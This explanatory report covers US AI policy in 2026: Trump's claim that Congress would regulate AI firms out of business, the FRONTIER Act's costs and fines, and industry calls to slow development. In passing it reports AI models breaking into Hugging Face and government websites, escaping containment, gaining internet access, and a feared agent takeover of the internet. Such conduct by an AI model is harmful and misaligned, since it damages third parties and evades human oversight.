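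By August 2026, only Kratsios still had a government post, and he had worked in Trump's first White House before joining Scale AI. Sacks continued to advise from outside the government. Wiles, Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were mainly responsible for the June order on model reviews, according to Claims Journal (2026). None of the three had come to the government from an AI company. The appointments explain Trump's policy in 2025 better than they explain his response to the July hacks.

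The evidence on access is better. The review period in Trump's June order shrank after the industry complained, and in July three companies commented on a draft that the public could not read. A government that wants to test a company's unreleased models has to discuss how to do it with the company, but it does not have to hide the result of those talks from everyone else, including smaller developers who might want to take part.

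### Do the ties explain the response?

"Inaction" describes the administration's response to the July incidents better than it describes its overall AI policy that summer. In June, the administration had forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users. Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" during its talks with officials before releasing GPT-5.6, but did not explain what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). In mid-July, CNBC's sources said the administration had begun to decide which companies could use new frontier models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, according to the reposted version of the story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Google also let the government examine a new cybersecurity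 model before its release.

The treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI is mixed evidence of favoritism. Anthropic, which had quarreled with the Pentagon, lost two products over a flaw in one model's guardrails. OpenAI's president had helped give MAGA Inc. $25 million, and when the company's models broke into another company, the White House monitored the situation but took no public action. That contrast makes favoritism look plausible. But Anthropic disclosed its own intrusions on 30 July, and the administration took no public action over those either. If donations had protected OpenAI in July, Anthropic should have fared worse. A week is a short time to judge by, though, and officials may have been doing more in private.

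The timing also weakens the argument from donations. Trump's hands-off policy dates from January 2025, and the Brockmans donated that September. Before that, Greg Brockman's largest federal donation had been $2,700 to Hillary Clinton's campaign in 2016, according to NOTUS. He said he supported policies that advance American innovation, so he may have been rewarding a policy he already liked. His gift could still have made Trump less willing to change that policy after the hacks, but donation records cannot show whether it did.

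Trump's own explanation, which he had repeated for months, was competition with China. It is probably sincere, but it is hard to separate from the industry's interests, because the companies use the same argument and it usually leads to the policy they want. One exception is the sale of advanced chips to China, which can profit an American company but also help China catch up. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips there, over the objections of many people who wanted to slow China down. He argued that such sales kept the world dependent on American technology.

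The review was new, which explains some of the delay. OpenAI's disclosure came 11 days before the deadline for creating the review, and officials had little reason to announce a second system before finishing the first. This does not explain why they kept the finished framework private. The secrecy also makes favoritism harder to disprove, because outsiders cannot check whether two companies with similar models receive the same treatment without knowing the threshold or the list of trusted partners.

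The divisions in Congress explain why there is no law, but not why Trump has not asked for one that would require safety tests. Two weeks before the Reuters article, members of both parties had introduced bills that would have given his administration power to stop a dangerous model, and on 29 July he spoke only of "controls".

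## The Punchbowl News interview of 7 August 2026

Punchbowl News recorded its interview with Trump on Thursday 6 August and released it the next day as an episode of its video show, *Fly Out Day*. They spoke in the Roosevelt Room of the White House for just over 30 minutes, mostly about Congress and the November midterm elections.

### The words on record

In the Reuters story, Rozen quotes only three words of Trump's remark about AI, "out of business", and paraphrases him as saying that Congress wants to regulate the AI industry. She printed neither the question nor the rest of his answer. Jake Sherman of Punchbowl, who interviewed Trump, did not mention AI in his own written account, *Trump on Thune, Johnson, Jeffries and his GOP enemies* (Sherman, 2026).

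The paraphrase does not show whether Trump accused all of Congress or only some members, or whether he qualified the claim. He often qualified his earlier remarks on AI. In July, for example, he told CNBC that "some guard rails" were necessary but added in the same sentence that the government should do as little as possible.

In another part of the Punchbowl interview, Trump discussed his relationship with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and two outlets gave different impressions of it by choosing different quotations. When Sherman asked about the "disconnect" between the two men, Trump answered that "we have no disconnect, we have a good relationship", according to *Trump Opens Up About His Relationship With Thune* (Rodriguez, 2026), in the Daily Signal. CNN's *Trump distances himself from voter frustration with GOP* (Iyer, Treene and Graef, 2026) quoted him as saying of the same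 relationship, "I do have disagreements."

In the published quotations, Trump did not name an AI bill or threaten to veto one. The closest he came to a veto threat was saying that he had "great blocking power" and would "be just saying 'no, no, no'" (Axios, 2026). He was talking about what he would do if Democrats won the House, so the comment is not evidence of his plans for the AI bills.

### Trump's complaints about Congress

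Trump's main grievance that week concerned the SAVE America Act, a bill that would require people to prove their citizenship when they register to vote and to show identification at the polls. He wanted Thune to hold a vote on a budget resolution that would let Republicans pass parts of the bill by a simple majority. Thune told him that they could not get even a simple majority. Trump wanted the vote anyway, to see who opposed him, and he declined to support Thune for another term as leader.

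He also expected trouble in the midterms. He said many of his voters were "very angry at Republicans", but "they're not angry at me". A CNN poll that Iyer and colleagues cite showed Democrats leading by eight points among registered voters. Trump was friendlier than usual about Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat who would probably become speaker if Republicans lost the House. "I'd probably get along with him very well," he said, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says he could work with Jeffries if Democrats retake majority* (2026).

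Trump was already distancing himself from an unpopular Congress in the interview when he complained about AI regulation. The Daily Beast's *Trump Desperately Passes the Buck in Stunning Blue Wave Admission* (2026) pointed out that his own party held narrow majorities in both chambers. Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson, whom Trump called a "fantastic person", largely controlled which bills reached a vote, and none of the frontier AI bills had left committee. House Republican leaders had endorsed Trump's own AI framework in March.

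The AI bills had sponsors from both parties. Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor, was a Republican. The three bills introduced in late July came from nine members of Congress, four of them Republicans. Other members had called for mandatory rules, but there was no sign yet that any of the bills had majority support.

Republicans who supported AI rules had some reason to worry about what Trump thought of them. He told Punchbowl that he could spend MAGA Inc.'s money, about $400 million by then, "on pretty much anything I want". In May he had worked to defeat Senator John Cornyn of Texas in the Republican primary. But he also promised to use the money to help Republicans, and there is no record of him linking it to anyone's position on AI. His habit of punishing Republicans also hurt him. Sherman described Cornyn and three other Republican senators whom Trump had turned against as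 "free agents on nearly every vote".

### What Trump may have meant

On the broadest reading of the remark, Trump opposed any federal law that would bind AI companies. Much of his record fits this reading. He had revoked Biden's order on AI and ruled out compulsory licensing in his own June order, and his March framework included no safety tests for frontier models. In September he went further, dismissing calls for AI rules by saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Because he said this a month later, it is only weak evidence for this reading of the August remark.

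Trump had been asking Congress for an AI law since November 2025, which counts against this reading. Kim (2026) described the March framework as a "legislative blueprint" in the AP report *The White House has a plan for AI regulation*. The framework would have placed a binding duty on AI services to protect children. Axios doubted at the time that the White House was serious about passing a bill, and thought it mainly wanted to show that it had tried. Even if Axios was right, Trump's official position was that Congress should pass a law, provided it put few duties on developers and overrode the states.

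He may instead have been thinking of the bills then before Congress, which the timing makes plausible. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act were two weeks old, and on the day Trump recorded the interview, Ted Lieu said on CNBC that the AI Kill Switch Act should pass that year. The White House had already been skeptical of strict requirements in June, when the draft Great American AI Act appeared. The FRONTIER Act would also have limited the president's power to restrict a dangerous model, which Trump might have disliked even if the bill had cost companies nothing. But this reading depends on the timing alone, since the three quoted words could apply to any of the bills or to none in particular.

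The remark may also have been a passing exaggeration, like several others Trump made in the interview. He compared the United States to "a Third-World country" because of how it runs elections, and claimed that no president had done as much for Alaska. He had used similar language about AI in December 2025, when he accused Biden of trying to "paralyze this industry". But people usually exaggerate about things they do oppose, so the remark could be overstated and still reflect a real dislike of the bills.

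Trump's earlier statements suggest another explanation, that he objected less to control over AI companies than to Congress exercising it. In April he agreed that there "should be" safeguards such as a kill switch. In June he said he would use the Defense Production Act to control AI if he had to, and on 29 July he said, "We're looking at controls." Each time, he was talking about what his own administration might do. His Commerce Department had also forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June without needing a new law. A president who likes to intervene case by case has reason to resist a statute that defines when he may do so, whatever its effect on the companies.

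On the available evidence, the remark shows that Trump disliked the prospect of strict AI rules from Congress. It is too short to show which provisions he disliked or whether he would have vetoed a bill.

### Coverage and replies

Most news organizations ignored the remark, including CNN, Axios, the Daily Signal, the Washington Examiner and the Daily Beast, whose reports on the interview concentrated on Thune, Jeffries and the midterms. The remark was easy to overlook because those were bigger political stories that day and the interviewers had left it out of their own write-up.

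Rozen presented it as part of a "widening debate" about how aggressively to police an industry that had "largely operated without new federal rules". She added that the proposals in Congress had not moved forward. Both points fit poorly with the idea that Congress was about to close the industry down. She linked the urgency of the debate to the July security incidents, writing that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had "escaped containment". That was imprecise, because Anthropic's models had not needed to escape to get online.

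Other outlets built larger claims on the Reuters story. PYMNTS's *Trump Pushes Back on AI Rules as Congress Weighs Tighter Controls* (2026) credited Trump with arguing that lawmakers risked burdening a fast-growing industry just as security concerns were rising. It concluded that Washington was increasingly divided over whether to impose significant new restrictions. That fairly describes the wider dispute, but PYMNTS had only the same three words from Trump to support it.

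*Trump Blocks Mandatory AI Audits* (2026), a trade-press article, made the strongest claim about the interview, inferring that Trump would oppose the FRONTIER Act's audits and might veto them. Its headline was wrong, since a remark in an interview cannot block a bill. The article also said the bill covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires audits twice a year, but those terms come from the June draft, not the FRONTIER Act.

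Journalists had also stretched Trump's words in the opposite direction. In May, a reporter said in an NPR report carried by WLRN (2026) that Trump had told Fox News "there should be regulations around AI". If she meant the April interview with Maria Bartiromo, he was asked about safeguards and a kill switch and answered "There should be". He did not mention regulations or a law. Within four months, reporters had used two very short answers to portray him first as a supporter of AI regulation and then as an opponent of all of it.

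The coverage contains no direct reply to Trump from the bills' sponsors or from an AI company. PYMNTS set his remark beside criticism from Steve Bannon and Senator Ron Wyden, but neither man was answering it, because Reuters had published their comments on 6 August, the day before the interview came out. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had little to gain from an argument with Trump, who had not publicly attacked their bill by name and whose signature they would need. The large AI companies also had little to gain, because they were still working out the voluntary review of new models with his officials.

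### NIST's proposed evaluation guidelines

On the day Punchbowl released the interview, NIST proposed guidelines for evaluating AI systems and asked for public comment. NIST said they were for organizations that want to "measure the impact of their AI systems", which seems broad enough to include a bank or hospital that uses AI, as well as the companies that develop it. The bills in Congress, by contrast, put most of their duties on a small number of developers.

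The guidelines are voluntary, and NIST has no power to enforce them. A developer following them would not have to delay a model or fix a problem that an evaluation uncovered. The guidelines are separate from the review under Trump's June order, whose terms were still secret, whereas anyone could read and criticize NIST's proposal.

Shared measurement methods are useful even if no law requires them. If two organizations test similar systems in different ways, a buyer cannot easily compare the results, and an auditor has no agreed standard to apply. Ike Harris, who runs the Frontier Security Institute, an AI and national security nonprofit, told Reuters that the proposal was a "first step" toward standardizing how the government evaluates AI "both for itself and for its contractors".

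Government contracts are the most likely way the guidelines could become compulsory for some companies. A federal agency can write a voluntary standard into a contract, and a company that wants the contract then has to meet it. The Pentagon already does this with NIST's guidelines on protecting sensitive information. If agencies did the same with the evaluation guidelines, AI companies that sell to the government would have to follow them without a new law from Congress. A developer that did not want government business could still refuse to follow them.

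Rozen reported the proposal as a separate development, and there is no evidence that the administration timed it to coincide with the interview. The proposal fits the approach Trump had taken since June, in which federal agencies set out how to test AI and companies decide whether to take part.

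## Would the bills have put AI companies out of business?

The ordinary costs of any of the three AI bills introduced in late July would not have put a company the size of OpenAI or Anthropic out of business. Trump's claim is more plausible for small developers, which the largest possible fines could ruin, and for any company whose main model the government suspended for months.

### The most drastic proposals

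Trump named no bill, so a fair test should include the harshest ones in circulation. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, had a bill that would give the government 50 percent ownership of AI companies. Shareholders would lose a great deal, but the companies would keep operating. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected to the bill. According to the same article, though, Trump hinted that he liked the idea of government stakes in AI companies, so his complaint was probably not about this bill.

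Sanders also wanted to pause construction of new data centers while Congress studied their effects on energy, water and climate, according to Legisletter, a website about pending legislation. A long pause would badly hurt companies that need more computing power every year, though they could keep using their existing data centers. Neither proposal was likely to pass a Republican Congress.

A more plausible target is the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democrat Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut introduced in the Senate in the fall of 2025. Caleb Knapp, who works for the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns for such laws, writes in *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) that the act would make developers submit their most advanced models for testing before release. The testing could delay every new model, and a company that waited long enough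 would lose customers to foreign competitors.

### Sacks and the "DMV for AI"

Sacks made the best-known argument against AI regulation about a week after the Punchbowl interview. He wrote on X that an AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state motor vehicle departments that Americans associate with long waits. He predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", and said the United States would fall behind China, which would not accept the same constraints. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports the exchange.

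Sacks was arguing with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and also accused him of regulatory capture. The accusation is that Anthropic frightens the government into writing strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which then eliminate start-ups and open-source models. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and favor smaller competitors. He pointed out that many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training.

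The two accusations lead to different predictions. Making every developer wait in a queue would hurt the whole American industry, which is roughly what Trump claimed. Rules that protect Anthropic from competition would help Anthropic and cause its smaller rivals to fail. That would be a good reason to oppose the rules, but it would not put the whole industry out of business.

Having to queue for approval is a serious objection to some proposals. Amodei wanted a federal agency, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that could block a model's release from the agency's first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The FRONTIER Act includes no such power. Its audits and outside assessments would follow their own schedule, and a developer could release new models in the meantime without seeking permission.

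Warner's bill would require companies to give a model to the National Security Agency at least 21 days before selling it. Trump's own June order asks for a wait of up to 30 days, though companies may decline. A company can spend much of such a wait preparing its launch.

### Would China gain?

Even a small delay could matter if Chinese developers are close behind. Fortune (2026) noted in January that some Chinese models, notably DeepSeek's, matched or beat Western ones on particular reasoning tasks. Kahn replies to Sacks that China already has stricter rules than the United States on data labeling and identifying AI-generated content. This reply is weak because a company can label its output without slowing its research.

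The FRONTIER Act would cover a Chinese developer that did business in the United States and met the size thresholds, but American officials would have trouble auditing it in China. A developer that only published its model weights would also have little reason to cooperate. American companies would therefore bear more of the cost. Whether they would fall far behind Chinese competitors depends on how large that cost is, and for the biggest American companies it looks small relative to their revenue.

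### Rules and lawsuits that come later

A better objection to the FRONTIER Act is that nobody could know its full cost when Congress voted on it. The Commerce Department would still have to write many of the detailed rules, and companies could not budget for them until it did. The department could also tighten the rules later, and a future administration might be much stricter than the sponsors intended.

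The bill limits this growth in some ways. The department would have to publish proposed rules and take comments on them, as agencies usually do. It could not lower the size thresholds to bring in smaller companies. Companies could still grow large enough to meet the thresholds, since the department would only have to review the thresholds every two years and might leave them unchanged.

Liability is a fairly small worry because the U.S. House bill gives people harmed by a model no new right to sue its developer. But a large developer would have to keep the full audit report for as long as it offers a frontier model, plus five years, which would create a written record of its weaknesses. A lawyer in a negligence case would certainly ask for that report. Damages after a catastrophe could bankrupt a developer, but state law already allows such claims, and the bill would leave that law in place.

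Free-market groups had been warning about compliance costs, mostly from state rules. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) argues that a patchwork of costly state and local policies could discourage investment and the founding of new companies. That argument partly favors a federal law like the FRONTIER Act, which would replace several sets of state rules with one.

### What companies already had to do

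Most AI companies have never trained a frontier model and would have no duties under the FRONTIER Act. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its Republican sponsors, said that it covered only a "handful of companies", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. He was right about the expensive duties, but it is less clear which companies would have the lightest ones. The bill counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training, so a start-up that fine-tuned somebody else's frontier model might itself count as a frontier developer. It would only have to publish reports on its models and report serious incidents, but it could still be fined up to $1 million a day.

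Much of the work would be familiar to the largest developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. OpenAI did not treat the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois as a threat to its survival. In July, its head of global affairs wrote that they were moving the country toward a common baseline (Lehane 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*).

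The FRONTIER Act would also preempt many of the state requirements. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, told Gizmodo that the June draft would leave OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic with less oversight than some states already required. That criticism applies less well to the July bill. Companies would no longer have to send similar reports to several states, but their total workload would probably rise, because the bill would give them less time to report incidents than California does and subject the largest of them to a verifier, which no state law discussed so far requires.

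A binding framework could also make it harder for a company to loosen its safety commitments, a burden that would not show up as a compliance expense. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says that each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments over the previous two years. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could still loosen its framework, but it would have to publish a justification within 30 days and stay above the Commerce Department's minimum. This restriction would hurt a company most when a competitor was about to overtake it.

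### Who endorsed the FRONTIER Act

No major AI developer appears to have endorsed the FRONTIER Act by 7 August. Within a week of introducing the bill, Representative Lori Trahan published ten favorable comments in *What They're Saying* from nine organizations, all think tanks, research institutes or advocacy groups.

Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favors technology and markets, called the bill "light-touch" and liked that it would "leave the rest of the ecosystem alone". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it was the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, but expected that passing it would be a "heavy lift".

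Several supporters wanted a stricter bill. Fathom, a nonprofit that takes no money from AI developers, asked for ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Both organizations promote outside checks on AI, which the bill was built around, so they had a particular reason to like it. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had criticized the June draft, later endorsed the bill, according to a statement by Trahan on Capitol Releases. ARI considered the bill an improvement but withheld its approval. In its statement, ARI objected to the preemption of state laws and the lack of a channel for whistleblowers.

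The closest thing to industry support came from TechNet, a trade group of technology executives. Its president, Linda Moore, said the group welcomed "the continued evolution of the conversation" and looked forward to working with the sponsors. She called their June draft a "constructive starting point". Her comments were friendly but did not commit the group to any position.

The leading developers had asked for federal rules without backing this bill:

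- Anthropic asked Congress in June to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models, as reported in The Star's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Amodei's proposed agency would have had more power over releases than the FRONTIER Act gives anyone outside an emergency.
- OpenAI published a blueprint in June for a "durable federal framework", in OpenAI's words. Sam Altman also proposed an American-led international body, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to certify companies and countries.
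- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight. Its reviews would start as voluntary and could become a condition of selling a model.

Neither the three companies nor Meta, Microsoft or xAI seem to have taken a public position on the FRONTIER Act itself in its first two weeks. They may have disliked it, wanted changes first, or seen no point in quarreling with a White House that disliked strict rules. Still, companies that expected regulation to destroy them would hardly have published plans for it. The capture theory offers a less flattering explanation for those plans, and Axios agrees with part of it, since start-ups and open-source developers lack the lawyers and security staff that the leading companies already employ.

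### Audit costs and fines in numbers

The FRONTIER Act gives no price for an audit, and neither its supporters nor its opponents seem to have published an estimate. A rough calculation can still show which companies should worry about the cost.

If the yearly audit took four specialists a full year, at $500,000 each including overheads, it would cost $2 million. If the licensed verifier, which only the very large developers need, used 40 such people, it would cost $20 million. These assumed costs leave out the developer's own staff time and the registration fee, which the bill ties to the cost of running the register.

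The revenue figures for the first two companies in the table come from the bill's thresholds. A company becomes a large developer once it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over 36 months. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Dividing the revenue thresholds by three gives the yearly averages. The third company is Anthropic, whose annual revenue run rate (its current pace of sales extended over a year) had reached $65 billion by August, according to a Bloomberg story that Kahn cites. The calculation assumes that Anthropic had also met the $10 billion spending threshold for a very large developer.

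| | Just above the large threshold | Just above the very large threshold | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $16.7 million | $1.67 billion | $65 billion |
| Assumed cost of outside checks | $2 million | $22 million | $22 million |
| Outside checks as a share of revenue | 12% | 1.3% | 0.03% |
| Maximum fine, one violation for one day | 6% | 0.06% | 0.002% |
| Maximum fine, one violation for 30 days | 180% | 1.8% | 0.05% |
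| Maximum fine, one violation for a year | 2,190% | 22% | 0.6% |

The costs would be trivial for Anthropic. Even if outside checks cost ten times as much as assumed, they would take only about 0.3 percent of its revenue. The run rate may overstate the company's annual revenue, but its latest reported quarter brought in more than $11.5 billion, equivalent to more than $46 billion a year. The maximum fine for a year-long violation would be 0.8 percent of $46 billion. Anthropic would owe $65 billion only after about 178 separate violations, each lasting a year and drawing the maximum fine.

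The result is much less certain for the smallest large developer. The audit would take 12 percent of its revenue, which would be a heavy burden for most businesses. But this company spends an average of $333 million a year on AI, so it depends on investors' money, and the audit would add only 0.6 percent to that spending. If the audit cost ten times the assumed price, it would exceed the company's entire revenue and equal about 6 percent of its AI spending. Investors might still pay for it.

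Revenue is also rarely spread evenly across years. If the company had earned all $50 million in the latest year, the audit would cost 4 percent of that year's revenue. The conclusion about fines would still hold, because the maximum fine over a full year would be more than seven times its revenue. That fine would also exceed the company's average yearly spending on AI.

The bill could bankrupt a small developer that broke the law for months and received the maximum penalty. The company could usually stop the penalty from growing by publishing the missing report or hiring the auditor. The government would have to sue to collect the fine, and a court could set a much lower one. A young company might still reasonably prefer a cap tied to its revenue.

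The other July bills could be harsher. Warner's bill has no minimum company size, and its lowest fine, $100,000 a day, would total $36.5 million over a year, more than twice the small developer's revenue. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that earned $500 million a year from a covered system and defied a shutdown order could owe the full $500 million after 25 days.

### What a suspension would cost

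The power to suspend a model is not in the table because its cost depends on how often the government uses it and for how long. The estimated loss from a suspension is the company's daily revenue multiplied by the share that comes from the suspended model and by the number of days the suspension lasts.

At an annual run rate of $65 billion, Anthropic takes in about $178 million in revenue a day. If all of that came from a single model, a full 45-day provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would cost the company $8 billion, or 12 percent of a year's revenue. Adding a 90-day final order would bring the loss to $24 billion, or 37 percent. If the model earned only half of the company's revenue, the losses would halve. They would be larger if customers left for a competitor and stayed there.

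The frequency of suspensions matters just as much. A 45-day suspension once every ten years would cost an average of 1.2 percent of annual revenue, which a profitable company could absorb. A 45-day suspension every year would cost 12 percent and probably drive away customers who needed a reliable service. Repeatedly renewed final orders could close a company with only one product.

The small developer could fail long before lost sales became a serious problem. Over 45 days, it would lose only about $2 million in sales, but if it kept spending at its usual pace, it would go through another $41 million while its investors wondered whether the model would ever return.

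Anthropic went through a milder suspension in June, when it switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls that lasted more than two weeks. Its run rate still rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by August, and it reported positive adjusted operating income for its latest quarter, which probably included the shutdown. This suggests that an AI company can survive a short suspension, although both models were new and customers could still use Anthropic's older ones.

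An order under the FRONTIER Act could apply only to certain users or uses, leaving the rest of the business alone. The secretary of commerce would have to lift it once the danger had passed, and would have 14 days to answer a company's request to do so. The June export order came with no such timetable. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reported that House members from both parties wrote to the administration that month to ask why it had acted and whether other companies should expect the same. The bill would add a new power but also restrict improvised methods like the June order, so it is hard to predict whether companies would face more suspensions or fewer.

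### Aviation, drugs and finance

Kahn compares AI with restaurants, which must follow food safety and labor rules, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000. He concedes that large chains probably find the rules easier to follow. The example shows that competition can survive regulation, but it is a poor guide to an industry with a handful of leaders, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model.

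Aviation is a closer comparison. A manufacturer needs the FAA's approval before it can sell a new airliner, and the agency can ground one already in service. It grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for about 20 months after two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing lost billions of dollars but stayed in business. A suspension of the same length would do far more damage to an AI developer, because many of its customers could switch to a competitor in an afternoon, while airlines that wanted a different plane would have had to wait years for one.

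Drug companies face a stricter system than any of the July bills proposed. They must run trials, often for years, and convince the Food and Drug Administration that a drug is safe and effective before they can sell it. The industry makes large profits anyway, partly because patents limit competition once a drug is approved. An AI model may be out of date within months, and no patent would stop a rival from releasing a better one. A drug-style approval process could therefore do real harm to AI developers, but the FRONTIER Act does not create one.

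Banking offers the best evidence for Sacks's worry about small companies. Regulators examine American banks regularly and can close failing ones, yet the largest banks have prospered. But very few new banks opened in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis, when the rules became stricter. Low interest rates also made banking less profitable in those years, so economists disagree about how much of the drop in new banks to blame on regulation. Banks also get government deposit insurance in return for supervision, while the FRONTIER Act offers AI developers no comparable benefit beyond relief from some state laws.

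## Trump and Congress from mid-August to the end of September 2026

In the weeks after the Punchbowl interview, several AI industry leaders asked for the kind of oversight that Trump had warned would ruin the industry. Trump still opposed new laws, and Congress passed no limits on frontier models before its members left to campaign for the midterms.

### OpenAI's pauses and Coxon's resignation

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the models it planned to release next. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model when it succeeds at a task. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold, though smaller runs continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. It was reacting to its models' attack on Hugging Face in July and to tests suggesting that an upcoming model,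 Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI was also moving resources into safety work, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October. Those dates come from OpenAI's later account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) dates the pause to 25 September, probably because the public learned of it that day. On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

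No law required either pause. Together they lasted about 25 days, slightly longer than the 21 days that Warner's bill would make a company wait before selling a new model. A pause in training arguably costs a company more than a delay in sales, since the company can keep training its next model while the government examines the last one. Investors do not seem to have panicked. By 29 September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). But OpenAI could end its pauses whenever it liked, and investors might have reacted differently to one that only the government could end.

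In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in an X post that went viral. Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence that improves itself. One researcher's resignation is weak evidence of how dangerous the models were. But the next day Anthropic disclosed the fourth intrusion that its July search had missed, and Lau and colleagues list further disclosures that month from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. OpenAI's models had broken into or probed outside systems, including US and Australian government websites.

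### What the chief executives agreed to

On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down, giving two reasons in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was his fear that, within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

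Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

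He committed Anthropic only to the first step. He wrote that the second would need help from governments because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. He also said that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

Three rivals responded within nine hours. The table combines their words, taken from Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), with the commitments that Lau and colleagues list.

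| Executive | Position on 12 September | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Proposed the three steps | Access for outside evaluators |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" | The same access |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | None |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct but wanted to work through the details | None |

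None of the four named a speed limit or a date. "Hit the brakes" therefore overstates what they did that day, although Berkowitz asked whether they would agree on what "slow" meant. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman said that he would welcome a "federal framework" of safety standards, but that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

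Competitors who agree to produce less or delay their products risk breaking antitrust law, even if their motives are good. Within about a week, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action accusing the four companies behind them of illegally coordinating a slowdown. The companies could let evaluators in without help from Washington, but a binding agreement on pace would be much safer for them legally if Congress authorized it.

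David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". OpenAI's pause eight days later partly met his challenge, though a security problem had prompted it. Nvidia's Jensen Huang continued to call the risks overblown.

### "A STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT"

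Trump rejected the executives' appeal almost immediately. In Ireland on 13 September, he called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force. The next day, in a series of posts on Truth Social, his social media site, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country already had one. CBS News reported that he also claimed the industry was already regulated.

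ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the rest of the posts. Trump called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "HOAX" and compared it to warnings about climate change. He said that a conspiracy against AI and data centers pleased only China. He also said that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, and offered this as proof that he had the situation under control. The same day, he phoned Huang during a podcast recording, and the two agreed that there was too much alarm about AI.

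One September post closely resembled Trump's August remark that Congress wanted to regulate the industry "out of business". He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that, "if strongly implemented", would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He predicted the same outcome as in August but was now complaining about the companies' own leaders, and he again named no bill. The phrase "if strongly implemented" leaves open the possibility that weaker rules would not do such harm, a condition absent from the three words that Reuters quoted in August.

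One plausible answer to his rhetorical question is that the executives did not expect to be bankrupted by the rules they wanted. Amodei had asked for inspectors, common standards and a slower pace. Two weeks later, Reuters reported on Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a public share sale, which laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, Basu writes. In the same document, Anthropic warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Amodei could have been wrong about what regulation would cost, but he had a large financial interest in getting it right.

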